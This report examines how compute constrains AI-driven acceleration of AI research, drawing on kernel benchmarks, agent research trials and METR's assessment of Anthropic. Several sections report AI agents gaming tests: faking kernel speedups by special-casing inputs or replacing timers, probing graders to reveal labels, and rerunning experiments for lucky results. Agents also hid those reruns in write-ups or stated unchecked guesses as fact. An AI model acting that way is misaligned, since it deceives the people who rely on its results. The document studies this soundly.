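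| Run | Days in total, each run 3 times shorter | Power | Days in total, every run 60 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 times | 60 | 30 times |
| 2 | 26.7 | 100 times | 120 | 900 times |
| 3 | 28.9 | 1,000 times | 180 | 27,000 times |
| 4 | 29.6 | 10,000 times | 240 | 810,000 times |

If training runs keep shrinking, the total training time stays under 30 days, however many models the company trains. If every run takes 60 days, the total grows without limit and progress can't keep accelerating. This difference is why Forethought concludes that retraining would probably delay a software intelligence explosion, not prevent it.

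Companies would have a reason to shorten their runs anyway. A run is largely committed to the algorithms it starts with, so a long one finishes with outdated methods. If algorithms improve at a steady exponential rate g, the effective compute of a run of length L that must end on a given date is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

This is highest when L = 1/g. With a threefold gain each year, g is about 1.1 and the best length is 11 months. Epoch AI argued in 2022 that no run should last longer than about 15 months, using similar reasoning that also counted hardware improvements and budget growth. If algorithms improved ten times faster, the best length would fall to 33 days. Such a run would use a tenth as much compute, and making up the difference would take about two years of progress at the old pace but two and a half months at the new one.

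A minimum run length breaks this pattern. If no run can take less than five days, the fourth model in the table arrives after about 37 days instead of 30, a small difference. After that, every new model takes at least another five days, so progress can stay extremely fast but can't keep speeding up through shorter runs. Such a limit would rule out the most explosive mathematical models, but it would do little to reassure anyone worried about rapid progress.

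Finding the 30-fold gains is a bigger difficulty. Even at Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold progress a year, one such gain takes almost 18 months, so a two-month run is now a small part of the cycle. If research became ten times faster, each gain would take about 54 days, and training would become a major delay. The schedule in the table also requires researchers to find the later gains within days, while the current run uses some of the chips they need for experiments. Forethought acknowledges that the calculation may not hold, because efficiency gains used to shorten runs cannot also be used to make the AI researchers more capable.

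Shorter runs may also make algorithms less effective. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers algorithmic improvements that help more at larger scale. In his invented example, a company triples its training compute in a year and measures an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. If it had kept training compute constant, the gain would have been 2.5 times. He doesn't expect this to slow a software intelligence explosion much, because he thinks companies measure progress every few months and compute doesn't grow much in between.

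But each training run in Forethought's schedule uses a third as many operations as the one before, so the fourth uses 1/81 as many as the original. An improvement that depends on scale would lose some of its value at every step, and researchers would have to find methods that work best in small runs. Kaplan's suggestion that runs could stay below 10^26 operations doesn't address this, because a limit on size doesn't require runs to keep shrinking.

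Some of the wait may be deliberate. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a pause of some days between training a new frontier model and using it for research on AI capabilities. In the schedule above, the third run takes about two days, so by then a one-week pause after each model would last longer than the training.

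## Measurements of automated systems engineering

A company that can't get more chips can still use the ones it has more efficiently. Chips in a large training run usually do less than half of the arithmetic they are capable of, because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B. Systems engineers try to reduce this waste by rewriting the programs that run on each chip, dividing the work better among thousands of chips, and finding out why runs crash.

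If code runs 1.5 times as fast, a company can run 1.5 times as many experiments on the same hardware without making any of them smaller. Optimizing code also suits AI agents, because they can often measure a program's speed and check its output within seconds.

### Writing faster kernels

A kernel is a small program that performs an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a chip. Much of the skill in writing one is moving less data. Nvidia's B200 chip can do roughly 2 quadrillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but its main memory supplies only 8 trillion bytes a second. Adding two long lists of numbers means moving six bytes for every addition, so the chip can do only about 1.3 trillion additions a second, less than 0.1% of its peak. If an earlier calculation produced the lists, a better kernel uses fusion, which means doing the addition as part of that calculation, while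 the numbers are still in the chip's fast memory.

Early language models were poor at writing kernels. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave models 250 tasks, from single operations to complete networks, each with a working program in PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks. A model succeeded if its kernel gave the right output and ran faster than PyTorch. On the first attempt, even the best models succeeded on fewer than 20% of tasks. When models could see error messages and timings and try again, success rose from 36% to 72% on short sequences of operations, but only from 12% to 18% on complete networks.

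Later models appeared to do much better, partly because the test was too easy. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the original rules. Those rules left a faster, slightly less precise mode of Nvidia's chips off, though users can turn it on with one line of code. With that mode on and stricter checks of the output, GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88, and none of the seven models tested beat PyTorch on average.

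This somewhat understates how useful the models were. They could not revise their kernels after seeing the timings, and GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 65% of the short sequences. An engineer could keep those kernels and throw the others away.

PyTorch's speed is also an arbitrary standard. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from Nvidia, instead compare kernels with the shortest time the hardware allows:

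minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory speed)

A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a baseline program and 1 if it reaches the minimum runtime. Agents that worked in several rounds and built on one another's solutions had a median score of 0.732, which means they removed about 63% of the baseline's excess runtime. If the baseline took ten times the minimum, a kernel with this score would still take 4.3 times the minimum. Speedup over PyTorch was almost useless for judging how much improvement remained possible, since a kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum.

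Agents have done worse against the kernels that companies use in production. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six coding agents on tasks from a system that serves models to users. The best reached 10.7% of the hardware limit, and none matched the kernel already in use. The agents could program well enough but lacked specialized knowledge, such as which of a chip's instructions to use.

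*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia and the coding company Cursor have run agents across whole libraries of kernels. It also cites a comparison in which agents with human help beat fully autonomous ones on every kernel in a contest, though the comparison didn't isolate what the people contributed.

### Speedups that weren't real

Some of the largest reported speedups came from exploiting the test. One KernelBench task uses ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were all positive, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test's input size and returned the numbers unchanged. It passed with a reported speedup of 374 times. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), some reported speedups exceeded 1,000 times because the kernel saved its first answer and returned it on every later run.

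Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agents' submissions for tricks such as hiding work where the timer couldn't detect it or replacing the timing function.

The hardware limit helps catch the crudest cases. A kernel that finishes before the minimum time has probably skipped some of the work, unless the estimate of the minimum is wrong. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes using the limit as an automatic check. But a fake that is only 1.3 times as fast as a genuine kernel could easily stay within the limit, and a search through thousands of kernels for the fastest will tend to pick out fakes.

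People therefore still have a role, but a different one. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, people wrote the testing rules and redirected the agents when progress stalled, but never edited the kernels.

### From a faster kernel to a faster run

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically, and builds on the best ones. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made an important matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini, Google's main family of models, 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken about 5% of the training time, and by Amdahl's law, even an instant version would have saved only that much.

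AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5% and found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. These percentages are small, but they apply to an enormous amount of hardware, and human teams had already made the easier improvements. AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimization time from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

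Gains can be much larger where people have done less tuning. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers while also improving the model. Google's engineers used it to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory in two days instead of months.

*FastKernels* (2026) is the most careful test of whether kernel speedups carry over to complete models. Five agents worked for a total of 6,900 hours on 384 tasks taken from real models. Their kernels were 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast in isolation, but the complete models became at most 1.25 times as fast. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without further changes. Tests of single kernels also didn't identify the best agent. One agent matched or beat another on isolated kernels at every difficulty level but scored a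 third as much on complete models.

### Anthropic's training-speed test

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task. Claude must speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the program must still pass its correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

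Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world training speedup, because the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A program that still does the same calculations on the same hardware can become 52 times faster only if the original used less than 2% of the hardware's capacity, so a run that already uses 40% could never gain that much. The test does show that models have become far better at this kind of work and now do it much better than a skilled person does in a day.

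In June 2026, Anthropic found that the exact figures were also less reliable than they looked, because the measured time depended on which type of processor each test ran on. It repeated the test on fixed hardware and got speedups of about 4 times for Opus 4, 61 times for Mythos Preview and 70 times for the newer Mythos 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached a speedup of only 33 times, compared with 51 times for the model before it, because it usually stopped after a single round of further improvements.

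Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that returns on additional work diminish quickly. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup of a difficult kernel with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours, so five times as much work makes the kernel only 1.5 times as fast. Mythos 5 achieved a 431-fold speedup, compared with 399-fold for Mythos Preview.

Models improve code much less when it is already very good. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. With a budget of 100 million tokens each, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the human record of 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable cut it to 1.83 seconds by shrinking some of the images. It also broke the spirit of the rules in several ways, and people had to regrade its work to find out how much of the gain was real.

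Models are still improving at such tasks. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, based mainly on how well it sped up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic.

### Coordinating thousands of chips

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers have to decide how to divide it. One method is a pipeline, in which each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. Each piece of text passes forward through the layers and then back again, so the later groups have nothing to do at the start of each update, and at the end they finish before the earlier ones. In a simple pipeline with p groups, if engineers split each batch of text into m pieces, the share of time that chips sit idle is

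(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 16 groups and 48 pieces, chips are idle 24% of the time. With 240 pieces, this falls to 6%, but each piece may then be too small to keep a chip busy. Engineers also have to choose how many copies of the model to train side by side and whether to split individual layers. The best choice depends on the network connecting the chips. Efficiency tends to fall as runs grow. Meta's utilization was 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384.

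Agents could search through many such layouts, but testing them at full scale would take many chips. The tests can be short, because a few updates are enough to measure a layout's speed. If each test took five minutes, 100 layouts would take about eight hours, or less than half a percent of a run as long as Meta's. Companies have published few examples of agents doing this on thousands of chips, so there is much less evidence here than for kernels.

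### Finding out why runs fail

Failures are common in large runs because so many parts have to work at once. Meta's Llama run was interrupted only about once per chip every five years, but it used up to 16,384 chips. Engineers limit the lost work by regularly saving the state of the model. A run that crashes eight times a day loses about four hours of work a day if they save every hour, and about 40 minutes if they save every ten minutes.

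Ordinary software already handles most of this, and Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work on only three of the 466 interruptions.

AI agents may help more with experiments, where researchers constantly run new code. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude examined the running jobs and tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes. It then reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, whereas Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days.

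How much compute this saved depends on what the chips would otherwise have been doing, which Anthropic doesn't say. The fix recovered days of experiments if the chips would have been idle, but it mostly saved labor if engineers could have undone the upgrade within minutes. Bugs that go unnoticed may waste more compute than crashes. If bugs made a fifth of a company's experiments useless, catching those bugs before the runs began would yield 25% more useful experiments from the same chips.

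Claude also makes mistakes that could waste compute. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude, while monitoring a software release, reported that it was healthy after checking for only one kind of error, while tens of thousands of another kind were piling up. In a sample of 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5, Anthropic classified 41 as cases where Claude had stated an unchecked guess as fact. An agent that made this mistake while monitoring a large training run could let it continue for hours after something had gone wrong.

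### The ceiling on utilization

A run that uses 40% of its chips' peak arithmetic can become at most 2.5 times as fast through better utilization, and reaching 60% would make it 1.5 times as fast. The full 2.5 is unrealistic because some operations have to wait for memory and chips have to exchange results. In the 100-day project, where instant coding leaves 50 days of experiments and training, a 2.5-fold speedup would cut those 50 days to 20.

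Lower precision raises the limit because chips can do roughly twice as much arithmetic each time engineers halve the bits in each number. The table shows the maximum possible gain for a run that started with 16-bit numbers and lost a tenth of its time to interruptions.

| Change | Largest speedup | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization rises from 40% to 100% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| No more interruptions | 1.1 times | 2.8 times |
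| 8-bit numbers | 2 times | 5.6 times |
| 4-bit numbers | 2 times | 11 times |

Real gains would be much smaller, both because utilization falls when faster arithmetic leaves chips waiting on memory for a larger share of the time, and because companies such as DeepSeek already train with 8-bit numbers.

Beyond this, a run can get faster only by doing less arithmetic. The savings tend to be small when the result has to stay exactly the same. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the best method since 1969 had needed 49. Larger savings come from changing the model, as with a mixture of experts, or its training data, as with the smaller images in the classifier contest.

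Lower precision or a different design, unlike a faster version of the same calculation, may make the trained model worse, and checking whether they do takes training runs. So once agents have used up the gains from utilization, they need experiments again.

### One gain, or many?

For a given model on given chips, better engineering relaxes the compute limit only once. Even the full 2.5-fold gain would equal about nine months of growth in the world's stock of AI chips, at the recent rate of 3.3 times a year, or about six months of algorithmic progress, at the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. In the economic model, it would raise the maximum pace of research by a factor of 2.5. The same work would make AI labor cheaper, since automated researchers run on similar kernels, but that gain is also limited.

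New chips and model designs create room for improvement because existing kernels don't suit them. Ouyang and colleagues note that FlashAttention appeared five years after the transformer, and that a version adapted to Nvidia's Hopper chips took until two years after the chips' release. If agents could do such work in days, a company would get most of the available speed from each new design almost immediately. These gains would recur with each new design, but they would not compound. A design that goes from 20% to 50% utilization runs 2.5 times as fast, but the next design may start at 20% again.

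Faster engineering could still change which ideas are worth pursuing. Microsoft AI rejected a layout that needed about 3% less arithmetic because it took longer to train. Better kernels or communication between chips might have reversed that decision, and might do the same for other designs that researchers abandoned because nobody had time to write fast code for them.

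## Trials of AI agents doing research on a fixed budget

Some trials give an agent the narrow task of speeding up an existing program. Others give it a research problem, some chips and a deadline, and let it decide which experiments to run. A good result doesn't prove that the agent reorganized the research, because an agent that tries hundreds of changes over a weekend may only be repeating the usual steps faster.

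### Seven hundred small changes

*Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) retells Karpathy's account of the autoresearch work behind the 11% gain that SkyPilot reported. In March 2026, an agent worked for about two days on a 12-layer version of Nanochat. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20 that lowered the loss. The gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer model. The time to train a model to GPT-2's level fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

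Karpathy had already tuned Nanochat carefully by hand, and only about one in 35 of the agent's changes helped. Those that did each saved, on average, a little over half a percent of the training time. Few researchers would spend an afternoon on a test with those odds, so the agent's cheap labor made it worthwhile to do a kind of research that people mostly skip. But Karpathy chose the small model, the time limit for each run and the single number to improve, so the agent was repeating a cycle that he had designed and already made very cheap to run.

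A Hacker News commenter pointed out that the published improvements were basically all hyperparameter changes and asked how an ordinary automatic search would compare. Karpathy replied that autoresearch is very different from such a search, partly because the agent can rewrite the code. He later described a second round in which he told the agent to look for ideas in a related project. The agent returned with more tuning but also with changes to the model's architecture, which drew on other people's work. Some of these changes helped, and the training time fell to 1.65 hours.

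Other automated searches have also made quick gains with familiar ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a search that tested each idea and built on the best ones cut the training time of a small GPT-style model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 in ten rounds. The language models supplying the ideas tended to stop finding better ones early. Training them on the results with reinforcement learning improved their average idea but not their best ones, because the models settled on simple ideas.

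The AI company Prime Intellect had agents reduce the number of steps needed to train a similar model. The starting program took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps after one day, closing 41% of the gap to the human record, and 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82%. No agent produced a fundamentally new method.

### Beating people on a scored problem

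Anthropic gave agents a less familiar problem in April 2026. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and one of its open problems is how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Researchers study this by having a weak model label the training data for a stronger one. They measure success as the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

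(strong model's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60%, training on correct labels gives 80%, and training on the weak model's labels gives 75%, the method has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the two models. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

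The comparison gave the agents several advantages. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they only tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit results for scoring as often as they liked. Some used this to cheat, for example by changing one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others trained from many random starts and kept the run that scored best by luck. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks.

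Tests on new problems are therefore more informative than the 97%. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The team then tried one of the better methods, though not the best, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The team suspects it set up this test poorly, since it tried only one way of extracting the larger model's judgments. But it also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular models and datasets, a common reason gains in small experiments fade.

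This trial also provides the clearest sign of agents changing how they work. During development, the team told agents to follow a fixed sequence: propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick check, train fully and analyze the result. The agents did better without a prescribed sequence. They often began with a quick, small experiment to test the assumption behind an idea, and trained fully only if the assumption held. This reorganizes the research by changing the order and size of experiments to save compute. However, good human researchers already work this way, and the evidence comes from development logs rather than a controlled comparison.

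The agents were worse at dividing the work among themselves. Without guidance, they soon converged on a few approaches, as Lambert would expect. They improved faster and reached a higher score when people gave each one a different broad direction.

More guidance can help when people already know a good procedure. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one chip to post-train small models. GPT-5.4 scored 23.2 on its own and 26.9 with human-written procedures for preparing data, training and testing. Versions post-trained by the models' developers scored 51.1. The procedures mostly prevented ordinary mistakes, such as putting training examples in the wrong format. Following them is useful, but the agent still organizes the work the way people do.

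### Ten agents, one recipe

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of post-training, *RSI Arena*. They gave ten agents, each running a different company's model, the same 30-billion-parameter base model and asked each to turn it into the best assistant it could. Each agent had six days, 1,000 chip-hours on a shared cluster of 64 chips, and $300 to run its own model. The team compared the results with the assistant Nvidia had made from the same base model.

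The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and Nvidia's assistant on 12 tests. The others closed between 32% and 57%. In blind comparisons, people rated Nvidia's assistant slightly above Astra's, but adjusting for length and formatting removed the difference. Nvidia's model had its reasoning mode switched off, so the agents did not match its full ability. Each agent then got three more days and the votes people had cast on its model. Astra's figure rose to 87%, but the median agent improved by only two percentage points.

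All ten agents used much the same recipe. They trained the model on public collections of instructions and answers, and six then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, as in DPO. Their achievement was doing this without human help. They still lost a lot of time to memory errors, full disks and waiting for chips. One job that needed eight chips waited almost 31 hours. Even on this small cluster, agents at one point reserved so much memory that chips sat idle while other jobs waited, and the organizers had to remove the bottleneck by imposing a limit.

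Chip supply did not limit most of the agents. Together they used 6,905 of their 10,000 chip-hours. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 chip-hours, having closed 41% of the gap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 999 chip-hours and also closed 41%. Astra chose its final model after 43 hours and found nothing better in the days that followed. Across the ten agents, the amount of compute used was almost unrelated to progress on the tests.

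This doesn't show that compute is unimportant for post-training. The agents differed in skill as well as in compute use, and each ran only once. A better agent might need fewer experiments to reach the same result and still gain a lot from running more. Measuring the effect of compute would require running the same agent several times with different budgets.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PARETORSI-GYM*, tested whether such gains carry over to benchmarks that agents never see. Over five rounds, agents chose training data in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming for models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. After each round they saw the models' scores on one set of tests, but the researchers kept another set hidden. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised the average score on the hidden tests by 2.3 points, a relative gain of 9.2%. Much of the gain came from medical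 questions on one model, which before training had often failed to finish its answers.

The agents had trouble improving everything at once. After the last round, all three of Claude's models were worse at mathematics than when Claude started. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, the visible scores peaked before the last round, so more rounds of the same process might not have helped.

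### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent something as good as a recent human discovery, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced the method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a failing program may get no feedback except that the program failed. SDPO also gives the model the error message and has it reassess each piece of its original answer in light of that message. Training then moves the model toward these better-informed reassessments. The method needs no stronger teacher model and no extra attempts.

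*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 chip-hours to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had no internet access and had not seen the SDPO paper. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

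When their methods didn't work, Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical experiments and picked the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol did not mention them in its write-up. Such reruns use compute without producing knowledge and create extra work for whoever has to check the claims.

The agents lacked ideas, but they also had trouble implementing known methods. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best result of all by rebuilding part of the method without acknowledging its source, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Even with access to the paper's text, an agent could not match the published score. An agent that can't get a known method to work will also wrongly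 discard good ideas of its own, and more compute won't help much if it draws the wrong conclusion from each run.

### Answering an open question

The other clear failure came from research without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

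They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, handpicked or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious ones when the tests failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data and concluded that no such signal was useful, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

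The agents chose cheap experiments that were too small to answer the question, even though each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent. This failure matters for reorganizing AI research because small experiments are the obvious way around a shortage of compute. Reviews by other AI systems identified many of the weaknesses that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments.

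The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems, except that Sol wasted its budget differently. According to R&D World, it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and left about 100 hours of its allotted time unused.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. They had also spent months on their own answers and might have favored those. Still, the flaws they described were basic enough that blind reviewers would probably have rejected the papers too.

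### Why some trials go better than others

Agents do well when they can score each attempt quickly and the score is close to what people want. According to Fortune, Karpathy argues that a swarm of agents can work on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient stand-in, such as training a smaller network. This is plausible, but it leaves out the hardest part of the compute problem, finding a stand-in that gives the right answer. Karpathy supplied the stand-in for autoresearch. Wen and colleagues similarly expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from running experiments to designing tests that agents can't exploit.

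Results also depend on how much room there was for improvement. Nvidia's base model had never learned to end its answers, so almost any competent training would make it a much better assistant. The published methods for supervising a strong model with a weak one had recovered only about a fifth of the gap. Epoch AI's agents, by contrast, started from an already strong method. Percentages from different trials are therefore weak evidence of which agent is the better researcher. An 11% gain on expert-tuned code may be harder to achieve than closing 76% of the distance to a standard assistant.

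Agents are better at combining and adjusting known methods than at inventing new ones. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving results on well-defined measures. If most of it depends on improving such results, today's agents could do a large share of the work.

Reorganizing research looks more like an open-ended task than a scored one. An agent that proposes a cheaper experiment gets no immediate score, because the proposal's value depends on whether it leads to the right decisions about large models. A company could turn part of this into a scored problem by asking agents to design small experiments that reproduce the conclusions of large ones it has already run. Agents might then become good at designing such experiments, at least for questions that resemble old ones. They would also try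 to exploit the score, so the company would have to hide some of its past results from them.

### Newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all their models tested in these trials, and newer models are clearly better at scored tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of working time to speed up a training script, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

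The testing company Vals AI gives agents 24 hours on one chip to write a program that compresses a file as much as possible. Fable 5.1's compressed file was 9% larger than that of NNCP, a strong existing compressor that uses neural networks, and Fable 5.2's was less than 1% larger.

Given these gains, the failures of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are weak evidence about what agents can do now. But both newer tests have a clear score, and the newer models in Epoch AI's trial still fell short on a method they had probably read about. Better judgment about which experiment to run, and at what size, would help more with reorganization than greater speed at a fixed task.

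### Budgets worth seconds of a company's compute

The trials used very little compute by the standards of a leading company. The table compares them with a pretraining run of 10^26 operations, treating all chips as equally fast. It includes the largest trial planned by OpenRSI, a research community that wants to give agents much bigger budgets.

| Project | Chip-hours | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
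| Vals AI's compression task | 24 | 0.9 seconds |
| RSI Arena, one agent | 1,000 | 36 seconds |
| Owen and Bye's invention task, one agent | 3,000 | 1.8 minutes |
| OpenRSI's largest planned trial, one run | 20,864 | 12.5 minutes |
| Pretraining run of 10^26 operations | about 70 million | 29 days |

A near-frontier experiment on 1% of those chips would use up an RSI Arena agent's whole budget in an hour. None of the trials included such an experiment, so they couldn't show whether agents would find a way to avoid one. Most of the trials started from small experiments that people had already designed. RSI Arena and Epoch AI's trial also began after the most expensive step, pretraining, which others had already done.

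Compute was also rarely the limiting input in these trials. The agents in RSI Arena and in the study by Kirgis and colleagues left much of their budgets unspent, and poor judgment or engineering problems usually limited them before the budget did. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology warns that other bottlenecks, including compute, might appear once agents overcome their current weaknesses. Trials in which agents fail for lack of judgment can't show how much a compute shortage would slow better agents.

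A more direct test would give the same agent the same problem with 10, 100 and 1,000 chip-hours, and separately vary how much it can think. If extra thinking made up for most of the missing compute, labor could replace experiments to that extent, at least at small scale. Economists can't easily do this with human teams, because people remember what they learned the first time, but researchers could repeat the test many times with an agent that starts each trial with no memory of the last. OpenRSI's budgets would allow a larger version, though its planned pretraining task uses models of at most about 2.5 billion parameters.

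## Observations from inside AI companies

Leading companies use AI agents in research with far more compute than these trials used, and their work includes near-frontier experiments. But their experience is harder to interpret because a company hires people, buys chips and adopts better agents at the same time.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published an assessment of Anthropic on November 5, 2026, based on what it called unprecedented access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. It did not try the unreleased models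 itself and relied on benchmark scores from Anthropic.

METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The assumption matters because going from 80% to 90% on a test is a bigger step if the remaining tasks are much harder than the rest.

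Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the change look larger. But the newest unreleased models continued the faster trend, so a single jump is a less likely explanation.

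Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They relied partly on evidence that outsiders can't check. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears most directly on reorganization. Even researchers who saw the redacted evidence were often unsure how to interpret it.

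Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Some close observers had expected a smaller speedup. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

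METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lorica adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

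### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. She is a METR employee but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the compute multipliers that researchers have found. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Doubling the growth rate of effective compute then requires multipliers to improve three times as fast, because 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. If multipliers used to contribute two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

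Finding multipliers takes both labor and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, so the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labor times compute. If experiment compute follows its previous trend, doubling the speed takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.

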